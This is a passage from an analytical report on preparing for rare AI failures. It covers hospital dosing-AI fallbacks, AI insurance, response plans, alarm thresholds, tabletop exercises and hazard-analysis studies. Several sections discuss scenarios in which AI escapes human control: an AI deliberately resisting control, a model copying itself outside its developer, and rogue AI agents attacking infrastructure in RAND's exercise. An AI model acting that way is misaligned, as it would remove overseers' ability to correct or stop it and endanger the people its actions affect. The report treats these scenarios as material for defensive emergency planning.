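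### Keeping the service going

A fallback covers any failure that makes the AI unusable, if people realise it is unusable and the fallback doesn't need the same equipment. The hospital's fallback needed 130 pharmacist-hours a day, but only 100 were available. Printed tables for common drugs could help. If they cut the average time from 6 minutes to 4.5, the work would take 97.5 hours, which the pharmacists could just manage if none of them were ill.

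People also lose skills they don't use. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, might explain the drop. But it suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume its staff will stay as good at working without AI as they were before it was introduced.

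The obvious remedy is regular practice. If the hospital ran a different tenth of its orders without the AI each day, pharmacists would work out 130 doses by hand, which would take 13 hours at 6 minutes each. That is a lot of time to spend on practice, although they would have spent some of it reviewing those orders anyway. Managers would also learn how long the fallback takes.

The hospital could also use a second supplier. If one company's service fails, the hospital can switch to the other, and if it runs both at once, a disagreement between them may expose a silent fault. If they disagreed on 3% of orders, pharmacists would have 39 to settle each day, which would take about 4 hours. The hospital would also have to pay for two contracts and train staff on both systems.

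The two products could share an underlying model and fail together, so the hospital should ask both suppliers which model they use and require notice before they change it. A second check that uses no AI, such as a fixed table of maximum doses, is even safer. It will miss subtle errors, but it won't share the model's mistakes. Neither arrangement helps if the patient's recorded weight is wrong, because every check will use the same number.

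### Paying for the losses

Reserves are money set aside for losses from any cause. They are useful for outlier events because nobody has to prove that a contract covers what happened. But if the hospital keeps $10 million in cash that could earn 5 percentage points more elsewhere, it gives up $500,000 a year. Money also can't undo permanent injuries, and managers with a large reserve may feel less pressure to prevent them.

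Insurance is cheaper when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The insurer expects about 10 claims a year, or $10 million, and if the losses are independent, it will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If the hospitals instead all use one model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the average yearly loss is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the year the model fails.

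Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that dependence on a few underlying models is the one truly new problem for insurers, because one developer's mistake could cause losses at many insured companies. Other AI threats mostly resemble risks that insurers already handle, or need better controls before anyone insures them. The study relied on insurers' public statements rather than signed contracts, so it probably overstates how much they would pay for.

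A hospital can also ask its software supplier to promise compensation, but the supplier may not have enough money to keep that promise. If 40 hospital groups each claimed $8 million from a supplier that could pay $50 million in total, they would get about 16 cents on the dollar.

### What insurance covered in late 2026

By late 2026, insurers were moving in opposite directions. More than 90% of insured AI risks came under older policies that neither expressly covered nor excluded AI, according to the broker Aon, cited in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. The industry calls this silent cover.

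Silent cover can be valuable because a broad policy may pay for a failure that its writers didn't anticipate. But insurers are starting to remove it. In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard American policy forms published optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage among other things. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

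Some exclusions are much broader. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley has one for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, it could rule out cover for an injury in which AI played only a minor part. Courts usually interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, but they hadn't yet tested these blanket exclusions when National Law Review published *The AI Exclusion Wave*.

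Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions in insurance policies. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned in October that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has told insurers that if their policies exclude AI, it will advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh represents buyers, so it has a commercial reason to object, but its size gives the threat some weight.

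A small market for AI-specific insurance is growing. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which could be ample for a hospital but is far less than a frontier developer's potential liabilities. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. It covers cases where an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Such a policy might suit a company in SaaStr's position.

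AI-specific insurance policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. A hospital could therefore lose its cover because its supplier switched models, a change that might itself cause a new failure.

Whether insurance pays may also depend on who was harmed and whether a person was involved. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis from December 3, argues that a company attacked by an autonomous AI agent may well be able to claim on its ordinary cyber policy. The company that ran the agent is less certain to be covered, partly because its professional policy usually requires a wrongful act by the company itself. In hospitals, malpractice insurance should pay if a doctor misses an AI's mistake, but that is less clear if the software acted without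 anyone checking. Removing a human check to save money could therefore weaken a hospital's insurance as well as its safety.

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the whole industry coordinated. Until then, a risk team should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers each of its main scenarios, and hold reserves for those it doesn't.

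### Choosing from a hundred safeguards

Gutfraind and Bier collected more than 100 strategies that don't require probabilities and showed how they could apply to systems built on large language models. They sort them into five overlapping categories:

- **Structural** strategies make a system sturdier, for example by dividing it into compartments.
- **Reactive** strategies detect trouble and contain it.
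- **Formal** strategies use set procedures or calculations, such as fault trees.
- **Counter-adversarial** strategies deal with opponents who adapt, for example by deceiving them.
- **Multi-stage** strategies spread decisions over time, for example by building a series of prototypes.

Some safeguards are rare in AI, such as the checkride, a practice borrowed from aviation in which an experienced person evaluates every new operator. A hospital could treat each new version of its dosing AI as a new operator and have a senior pharmacist check its first 500 recommendations.

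No team has time to consider every strategy in the catalogue for every project. Gutfraind and Bier suggest that a team can cut the list to a few dozen by asking how much harm a failure could do, what resources are available and whether anyone might attack the system. They have also used a language model to match strategies to parts of a project. Most of its raw suggestions were infeasible or too complex, but some were interesting enough for an engineer to develop.

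An earlier study by Shi and Gutfraind provides the evidence that the catalogue helps. They applied the catalogue to a deployed system that looked up information in a knowledge base, aiming to reduce made-up answers. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or used another 31%.

That suggests a long list can remind a capable team of ideas it has missed. It doesn't show that any of those ideas would reduce harm, because the percentages record judgements about one project, not the results of adopting the strategies. Gutfraind also compiled the catalogue, so an independent team might have judged it less favourably. The study didn't compare the catalogue with a simpler method, such as asking an engineer from another company to spend an afternoon on the problem. It is also only indirect evidence about outlier events, because made-up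 answers are a frequent error and the study didn't consider attackers.

Adding every promising safeguard would be a mistake, because safeguards can interfere with each other. Suppose an update makes the dosing AI recommend slightly too high a dose for 390 of 1,300 daily orders, and the dose limits block all 390. Pharmacists then have 39 extra hours of calculations a day, so they review the other 910 orders less carefully and miss more errors.

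Gutfraind and Bier propose refining a prototype over several rounds until its safeguards complement one another. The hospital would test its safeguards together under a heavy load. It could bring in extra staff one morning, set the dose limits low enough to block 30% of orders, and see how many planted errors the pharmacists still catch in the remaining orders.

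## Response plans and the exercises that test them

Besides testing its safeguards, the hospital has to decide in advance who may switch off the dosing AI at 3 a.m. and who phones the patients afterwards. It should write these decisions into a response plan, because there will be little time to argue about them during a crisis.

### What a usable plan contains

The hospital's plan for a silent dosing error might fit on two pages. Its main entries could be:

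| Part of the plan | What the hospital could write |
|---|---|
| Triggers | The link to the drug database drops, pharmacists correct 25 or more doses in a day, or AI-recommended doses appear to harm two patients in a week |
| Authority | Any pharmacist on shift can stop the AI, but only the head of pharmacy can restart it |
| Containment | Turn off the recommendations on every ward and hold any doses that haven't left the pharmacy |
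| Fallback | Pharmacists work out doses by hand, starting with urgent orders |
| Communication | Tell doctors within 15 minutes, then the supplier and other hospitals that use the software, then the affected patients |
| Evidence | Copy the software's records before anybody reinstalls it |
| Recovery | Restart on one ward, where pharmacists also work out every dose by hand for three days |
| Review | Meet within two weeks and correct the plan |

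The rule on authority makes the AI easier to stop than to restart. A pharmacist who stops it needlessly causes a day of delays, but one who waits for permission may leave a serious fault running all weekend. Restarting too soon could bring the fault back, so that decision can wait for somebody senior. The rule won't work if managers punish people who stop the AI in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

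It is easy to lose evidence while restoring a service. Reinstalling the previous version is often the quickest method, but if that erases the record of the AI's recommendations, staff can't work out which patients to phone.

Contact details also go out of date. San Francisco's dispatchers had a hotline number for Waymo, but one dispatcher still spent 53 minutes on the line. Someone should call every number in the plan a few times a year to check that a person answers.

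The order of the steps matters too. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that people need to contain an incident, which stops it from continuing, and also remove the threat behind it before they lift any restrictions. Gruetzemacher is writing about AI systems that have escaped human control, but the same logic applies to a ward. If the hospital restarts the software without finding out what went wrong, the same fault may recur.

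### Triggers based on harm

If a response plan is triggered by a known cause of failure, such as a lost database link, staff can act before anyone is hurt. But that trigger is useless against a different cause, such as a bad update. A trigger based on harm to patients works for any cause, although some patients will already be ill by then. A plan for outlier events needs triggers based on harm because planners may not have anticipated the cause.

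Waymo's new internal alert goes off when requests about dead traffic signals jump. It should help in another blackout, but perhaps not when cars stall for a different reason, as several did in heavy rain. An alert that counted stationary cars would cover both cases.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a similar weakness at companies that build frontier models. Their triggers are mostly internal, such as a test result showing that a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Mengesha wants them to add measures of harm in the outside world. One example is serious psychological harm among vulnerable people who talk to a model for long periods. Another is a model that copies itself outside the company but then fails to become more capable, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Neither fits neatly into the categories companies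 use.

Harm can be hard to trace to an AI. Patients fall ill for many reasons, and slow kidney damage may take weeks to show. The hospital's trigger therefore requires only that the doses *appear* to have harmed two patients. Staff stop the AI before looking for proof, so some alarms will be false.

### The cost of false alarms

The hospital can estimate how many false alarms to expect from the trigger that counts corrections. Suppose pharmacists normally correct an average of 13 of the 1,300 doses a day. If the corrections are independent of one another, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts. The faulty update described earlier makes 26 doses a day wrong. Pharmacists catch 75% of these, or 19.5 a day, which raises the average number of corrections from 13 to 32.5.

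| Corrections needed to set off the alarm | False alarms | Chance of detecting the fault on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 16 a year | 99% |
| 25 | About 3 every four years | 92% |
| 30 | About 1 every 70 years | 69% |

At 6 minutes a dose, each day without the AI delays 300 orders. Setting the alarm at 25 instead of 20 would avoid about 4,500 delayed orders a year. It would also make the fault slightly more likely to run for a second day, adding an average of about half a wrong dose each time such a fault occurred. The higher setting is better unless the delays are harmless.

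Mengesha notes that false alarms also damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. By the sixteenth false alarm in a year, pharmacists will probably assume that the next one is false too. The hospital could use both levels, so that 20 corrections trigger an hour-long check of a sample of orders and 25 stop the AI.

Even a well-chosen alarm threshold can fail. If pharmacists start trusting the AI too much and their catch rate drops to 40%, they will also miss many of the ordinary errors they used to correct. The daily count would then be about 17, which looks fairly normal. The alarm set at 25 would take about 20 days on average to go off, and by then more than 300 patients would have received a wrong dose. A trigger based on harm to patients might well go off sooner.

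### Three proposals for severe AI incidents

Planners for frontier models have much less to work with. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), examined cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Detection depended mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

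The recommendations are mainly about who should share information with whom. Governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers would write down how to escalate a warning and practise doing so. Governments would set up safe channels for developers' employees to report concerns and consider making incident reports mandatory.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) starts from China's existing emergency system. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases. Officials first try to prevent it and prepare for it, then watch for signs and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. A Chinese standards committee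 has since applied these phases to generative AI, with four levels of severity.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, in which they state in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. The proposal is more about preventing emergencies than handling them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it belongs to the first two phases, and compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

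Gruetzemacher considers cases where people have already lost control of AI. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan can help, so the only useful work is to make infrastructure harder for an AI to take over beforehand. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, the right response depends on the cause. For accidents, such as trading systems that interact too fast for anyone to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that people install in advance and can quickly reset. If an AI deliberately resists control, people would authorise increasingly drastic measures one at a time, up to shutting down power and other critical infrastructure.

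| | Somani and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main focus | Detecting, escalating and containing a loss of control | Preventing emergencies and spotting them early | Containment, recovery and sturdier infrastructure |
| What starts a response | Criteria that governments and developers still have to agree on | A test showing that a model has a dangerous capability | Left to other researchers |
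| Who acts | Developers, governments and AI safety institutes | Developers, under rules from regulators | Automatic systems for accidents, national security officials for hostile AI |

The proposals complement each other more than they compete, but nobody has tested any of them in a real emergency. Gruetzemacher's is the most specific about what to do, but it also has the most serious gap. It requires someone to decide whether an incident is an accident before choosing between an automatic stop and an escalating response, and this could be the hardest thing to find out. Circuit-breakers also seem poorly suited to some of the accidents, such as a society slowly becoming so dependent on AI that it can't switch it off. No sudden event would trip a breaker in that case, and stopping the AI would do great harm.

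Gruetzemacher's most useful argument for ordinary organisations is that leaders are more likely to approve a shutdown if they know that people can cope with it. If a hospital has enough pharmacists to work without its AI for three days, its leaders have less reason to hope that a warning is false.

### Incident-reporting deadlines

Reporting laws give governments some information after an incident, but often later than an emergency response would need it. Zhang and colleagues describe California's and New York's rules for large frontier developers and the EU's voluntary code. For California, they give only the deadline for urgent cases. The ordinary deadline comes from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade publication The Paypers.

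| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
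| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

In California, a developer that isn't sure whether anyone is in danger has to choose between two reporting deadlines, one 15 times as long as the other. A sensible plan would treat doubtful cases as urgent and correct the report later, since first accounts of incidents are often wrong.

A reporting deadline doesn't help until somebody notices the incident. Anthropic, for example, took months to notice that one of its models had entered a real organisation's systems. These state laws also cover developers, not the hospitals that use their models. A hospital that wants to hear about a fault the same day needs to require that in its contract with the supplier.

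### A registry of if-then plans

Two organisations' response plans can each be reasonable and still conflict. Suppose the hospital plans to ask its supplier for the previous version of the dosing AI within four hours, while the supplier plans to switch off every version for all its customers until it finds the fault. They may not discover the conflict until they need to use the plans.

Mengesha argues that frontier AI has this problem on a much larger scale. The leading developers have set thresholds, named the people who decide, and promised to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. These promises are mostly about preventing harm from the developers' own models. A cloud provider, a power company or a regulator can learn very little from them about what the developer would do once harm had begun, so these organisations might be discussing it for the first time in a crisis.

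Mengesha thinks this results from companies' incentives rather than an oversight. Preparing for a shared emergency costs a company money and can slow it down, while most of the benefit goes to others, so each company has a reason to leave the work to somebody else. A public commitment also leaves a company less room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

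1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for the scenarios. It gives the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The registry's staff compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes.
4. Participants rehearse the plans, and the panel updates the library after each exercise or real incident.

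The filed plans could stay confidential even if the scenarios were public. To encourage honest filing, Mengesha suggests giving organisations with good plans advantages such as easier access to government contracts. Organisations could also put down a deposit and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. The risk of losing the deposit would give them a reason to write vague triggers, so the registry's staff would need the power to reject plans that nobody could check.

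The supporting evidence is indirect. Mengesha cites experiments in which players together had to contribute enough money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to each player doubting that the others would contribute. A registry could reduce that kind of doubt, but nobody could use it to find the dangerous threshold, which is what the players didn't know.

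Mengesha also lists ways the registry could fail. The library might miss important scenarios, companies might file plans they don't intend to carry out or can't, and officials might treat a full set of documents as proof that everyone is ready. Countries and companies that distrust each other may not join at all. Mengesha would therefore start small, perhaps with one country or industry, a short list of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary crisis.

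### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has run tabletop exercises on AI emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and was designed for 10 to 16 people, who didn't have to prepare. They played senior officials advising the US president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

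The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on robots, drones, driverless vehicles and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide, for unknown reasons.

What the players wanted to do depended heavily on whom they blamed.

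| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, if possible with China in it |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

It would be very hard to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week. Players in every run therefore wanted a faster way to find out who or what was behind an attack, and whether it was deliberate. They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. As with the hospital's harm-based trigger, people can take these actions before they know the cause.

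The players didn't know which machines were most at risk, or how the government could shut down only those. Many of the machines would belong to private companies, some of them abroad. The government also had too few people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, since most of that expertise is in industry. Players in one run pointed out that the agents might have compromised the phone and computer networks that everyone would need to coordinate a response. In other discussions, some players wanted the public to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment the country needed.

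### RAND Europe's exercises in three countries

A year later, European officials struggled with some of the same problems in a less extreme simulated crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet.

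In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, an imaginary AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model, with few safety restrictions, for anyone to download. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer was then of little use.

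The officials had no agreed threshold for when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not evaluate the model independently and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. They also lacked a basic assessment of which public systems were most exposed, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. When they discussed what to tell the public, they found specific advice for the people most at risk more useful than broad warnings.

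Somani and colleagues had identified the same missing threshold in 2025. The two findings support each other, but less than independent findings would, because two researchers worked on both studies.

### How scripts steer the findings

Exercises like these are good at exposing gaps in authority and information. Anyone can check afterwards whether a country has an agreed threshold, or whether an official has the legal power to close a data centre. If either is missing, the gap is real no matter how unlikely the scenario is.

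Exercises can't show how likely their scenarios are. RAND's four groups all faced uncontrolled AI agents because the script included them. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised loss of control because the possible harm is so large, even though it's unclear how such a failure would happen. That is a reasonable way to choose a planning scenario, but, as with a premortem, imagining the failure can make it seem more likely.

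The script also shapes what the players ask for. Many of RAND's players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, largely because the agents had already spread worldwide by the second turn. The European officials worried about confronting a national champion because their script included one. Note-takers at the RAND exercise were looking for capabilities and plans the government might need, but nobody had to pay for them, so the exercise produced a long list of investments with no order of priority.

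The mix of players also matters. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places across RAND's four runs, and only the last run consisted entirely of current and former officials. Analysts may know more about AI than a real Cabinet would, but they probably know less about which orders an agency would carry out.

It's even harder to learn whether a plan would work. In a tabletop exercise, the designers decide what happens after the players act. RAND's players wanted quick attribution, but these runs couldn't show whether it would have improved their decisions. Smith and colleagues propose giving players quick attribution in future runs, along with ready-made plans to criticise. Comparing groups with and without quick attribution would provide stronger evidence, but the designers would still decide how well the attribution worked.

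In both scripts, the threat was real and got worse, so players who wanted to act early were right every time. That prepares players poorly for false alarms. Exercise designers should sometimes write a script in which the AI is working properly, and see how long people take to stand down.

A hospital can go beyond discussion by timing real actions. One evening, without warning, a manager could tell the pharmacist on duty that the dosing AI may be faulty. Observers would record how long it took to stop the AI on one ward, list the affected patients and reach the supplier. Staff could also ring 20 former patients who had agreed to help. If they reached only 12 on the first try, they should expect to reach about 130 in the scenario with 218 wrong doses. The hospital could then replace several guesses in its plan with measurements, though these wouldn't show how it would cope with an unfamiliar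 failure.

### The Bank of England's AI scenarios

Financial regulators have more experience with this kind of testing, and the Bank of England began extending it to AI in 2026. Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Bank to run AI-specific stress tests and accused it of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in her April *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), but agreed that stress tests were valuable. She said the Bank was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational testing. An industry group that the Bank helps to chair had also published two scenarios in which attackers use AI.

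The Bank is also investigating whether AI agents that trade in financial markets would all do the same thing at once, which economists call herding. Suppose ten funds use similar agents that each sell if prices fall by 2%, and each sale lowers prices by another 0.5 percentage points. A 2% fall would then become a 7% fall, even though each agent did what its owner intended. If the agents instead sold at falls of 2%, 3%, 4% and so on, only one fund would sell and the fall would stop at 2.5%.

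For this work the Bank has joined Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June, puts agents based on large language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare them with agents that follow simple fixed rules, find out what makes the language-model agents act alike, and test ways to prevent it. Simulations can run thousands of times, unlike exercises with senior officials, but how useful the results are will depend on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one. The results may also become outdated quickly as firms adopt new models.

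In *Agents of change*, a speech given on June 30, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need stops "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" in case faulty AI models cause a collapse. Breeden raised this as a question for research and didn't propose a rule. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall far enough. Because the harm itself triggers it, it works whether the cause is AI, a war or a false rumour. To use a kill switch on faulty models, somebody must first identify them, perhaps within minutes. Market-wide stops also have drawbacks, since investors who urgently need cash can't sell, and others may rush to sell when they think a stop is close.

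In the same speech, Breeden urged authorities to treat disruption at many firms at once as more likely than before. She asked whether banks should be able to take over one another's basic services in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks arranged to do in 2022, or rebuild their main systems from scratch. Having one bank take over another's services wouldn't help if the same AI failure had disabled both.

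The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes an exercise that explores weaknesses in how important firms handle operational failures of this kind. Firms take part voluntarily and in rotation. In 2022, they worked through a fault that corrupted payment data. They learned that, besides finding another way to deliver payments, they may also need to reduce the harm from late ones, for example by offering customers credit. The exercise led the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to change its limit on how much disruption to payments it would tolerate.

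The 2026 test is about the failure of a cloud computing provider. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test will include a frontier AI scenario and examine how firms and the wider sector restore their services. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of the firms that responded expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) says that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

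The authorities planned to rehearse their own response sooner, in a December 2026 exercise on how they would coordinate if several frontier AI incidents happened at once. Firms may have less chance to learn from one test before the next, because the Bank won't publish the findings of its cloud test until summer 2027, when work on the frontier AI test may be well under way.

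## How well the method works

Exercises can show whether staff can carry out a plan, but not whether the team planned for the right failures. Researchers have tested parts of the method, mostly in hospitals, but nobody appears to have tested all of it, from the first session to a real emergency. One reason is that, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, developers of frontier models still make comparatively little use of established hazard analysis.

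### Do separate teams find the same hazards?

If a technique reliably finds hazards, two competent teams that use it on the same system should produce similar lists. Separate teams at two hospitals in one English trust used FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. They divided the process into much the same steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. They also scored the failures so differently that they would have fixed different ones first. Together the teams found 83 different failures, while the method ecologists use to estimate fish populations gives a total of about 147 possible failures (50 × 50 / 17).

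*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two techniques at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of five staff used SWIFT, the guided "what if" brainstorm. Five others with matching jobs used a version of FMEA designed for health care. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service.

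| | SWIFT | Health-care FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly covered by the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Missing from the other list | 33 | 42 |

The FMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further work. Seven of these had no match on the SWIFT list, and the other five had only a partial match. Potts and colleagues estimated the total at about 190 risks, roughly 80 more than the two groups found between them. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

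The groups differed in members, available time and technique, so the study can't show which of these mattered most. Deciding what counts as a match also takes judgement. When two of the researchers compared the lists separately, they agreed only moderately at first.

The same problem arises when AI does the analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA and ran it with models from five vendors. It found between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, though some of that range may come from differences between the systems. An early version of the tool reported that the models disagreed completely, because they had used different names for the same things. The researchers then found that, for most kinds of entry, matching by meaning gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than matching by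 shared words, a figure they treat as an upper limit. Low overlap between two lists can therefore be partly due to differences in wording.

Evidence on human teams using STPA is harder to find. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a test in which several analysts would work separately and compare results, but leaves the test to others. It also warns that analysts with different perspectives may draw different diagrams of who controls what, and the rest of the analysis depends on that diagram.

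Even teams that start with the same hazard can disagree about how much it matters. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, asked 12 car-safety experts to rate two failures of a driverless pod. The experts worked in three groups and used the car industry's standard scale, which combines three ratings:

- **Severity** is how badly people could be hurt.
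- **Exposure** is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault could hurt them.
- **Controllability** is how easily people could avoid the harm.

The combined result runs from QM, which requires no special safety work, through A, B and C to D, the strictest. In the second of four rounds, two groups rated a pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist C, while the third rated it QM. All three groups gave it the highest severity rating. In the industry's table, a failure that severe gets a C only if exposure is at one of its two highest levels, and QM only if exposure is at one of the lower ones. The groups therefore disagreed about how often the pod would be in a position to cause the failure.

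That result gives only weak support to planning for consequences. In the next round, the same three groups disagreed about severity too, after the researchers had given them written rules meant to make their ratings more consistent.

### Do their lists match what goes wrong?

Researchers can also compare a team's list with records of real incidents. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) did this for the two antibiotic teams. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) did it for lung cancer radiotherapy at a British hospital, and cites a similar study by Yang and colleagues.

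| Treatment | Incidents | On the list | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two antibiotics | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 | 13 |
| High-precision radiotherapy (Yang and colleagues) | 33 | 20 | 13 |

In each case, the lists covered about 60% to 65% of the incidents. Many of the missed incidents were omissions or delays. Seven of the nine that the antibiotic teams missed were doses that nobody gave, which was also the most common type of incident in the hospitals' records. The radiotherapy team missed six delays, three appointment problems and two scans that staff should have taken but didn't. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their team had discussed what people might do wrong more than what they might fail to do. This gap is easy to close, because HAZOP's guide word "no" and the first of STPA's four questions both cover omissions directly.

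However, these studies didn't test prediction. The antibiotic incidents all happened before or around the time the teams started work, so the teams overlooked a type of failure that their own hospitals had already recorded many times. A list of failures that have never happened would probably miss more. The radiotherapy team's omissions were mostly minor, though, and none of the 38 incidents harmed a patient.

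The closest to an outlier among them was a software fault that the manufacturer called rare and unpredictable. It produced a treatment plan that the machine couldn't deliver, so the fault had no physical effect on the patient. Gilmore and Rowbottom conclude that no list can be complete, and that hospitals also depend on general safeguards and skilled staff to handle unforeseen faults.

Their study also shows that multiplying scores for severity, occurrence and detection can give a severe failure a low rank. Calling the wrong patient for treatment scored 10 for severity but only 2 for each of the others, so its product was 40 and it ranked 31st out of 36 failures. When the researchers sorted by severity first, it moved close to the top.

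A team can also miss hazards that lie outside its diagram. Earlier investigations at the warfarin service had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between it and other services, such as their family doctors. The workshop diagram covered only what the service controlled, and both groups largely missed those risks. Someone in the FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but the group set the question aside because it didn't fit the procedure. A hospital could make the same mistake if its diagram of a dosing AI leaves out the supplier or the patient at home.

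For AI, the nearest equivalent is a comparison of what people worry about with what gets into the news. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected the risks that developers describe when they share models on the website Hugging Face. They compared these with 967 risks from research papers and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports. The table gives each category's share of the total.

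| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Harm to society, the economy or the environment | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

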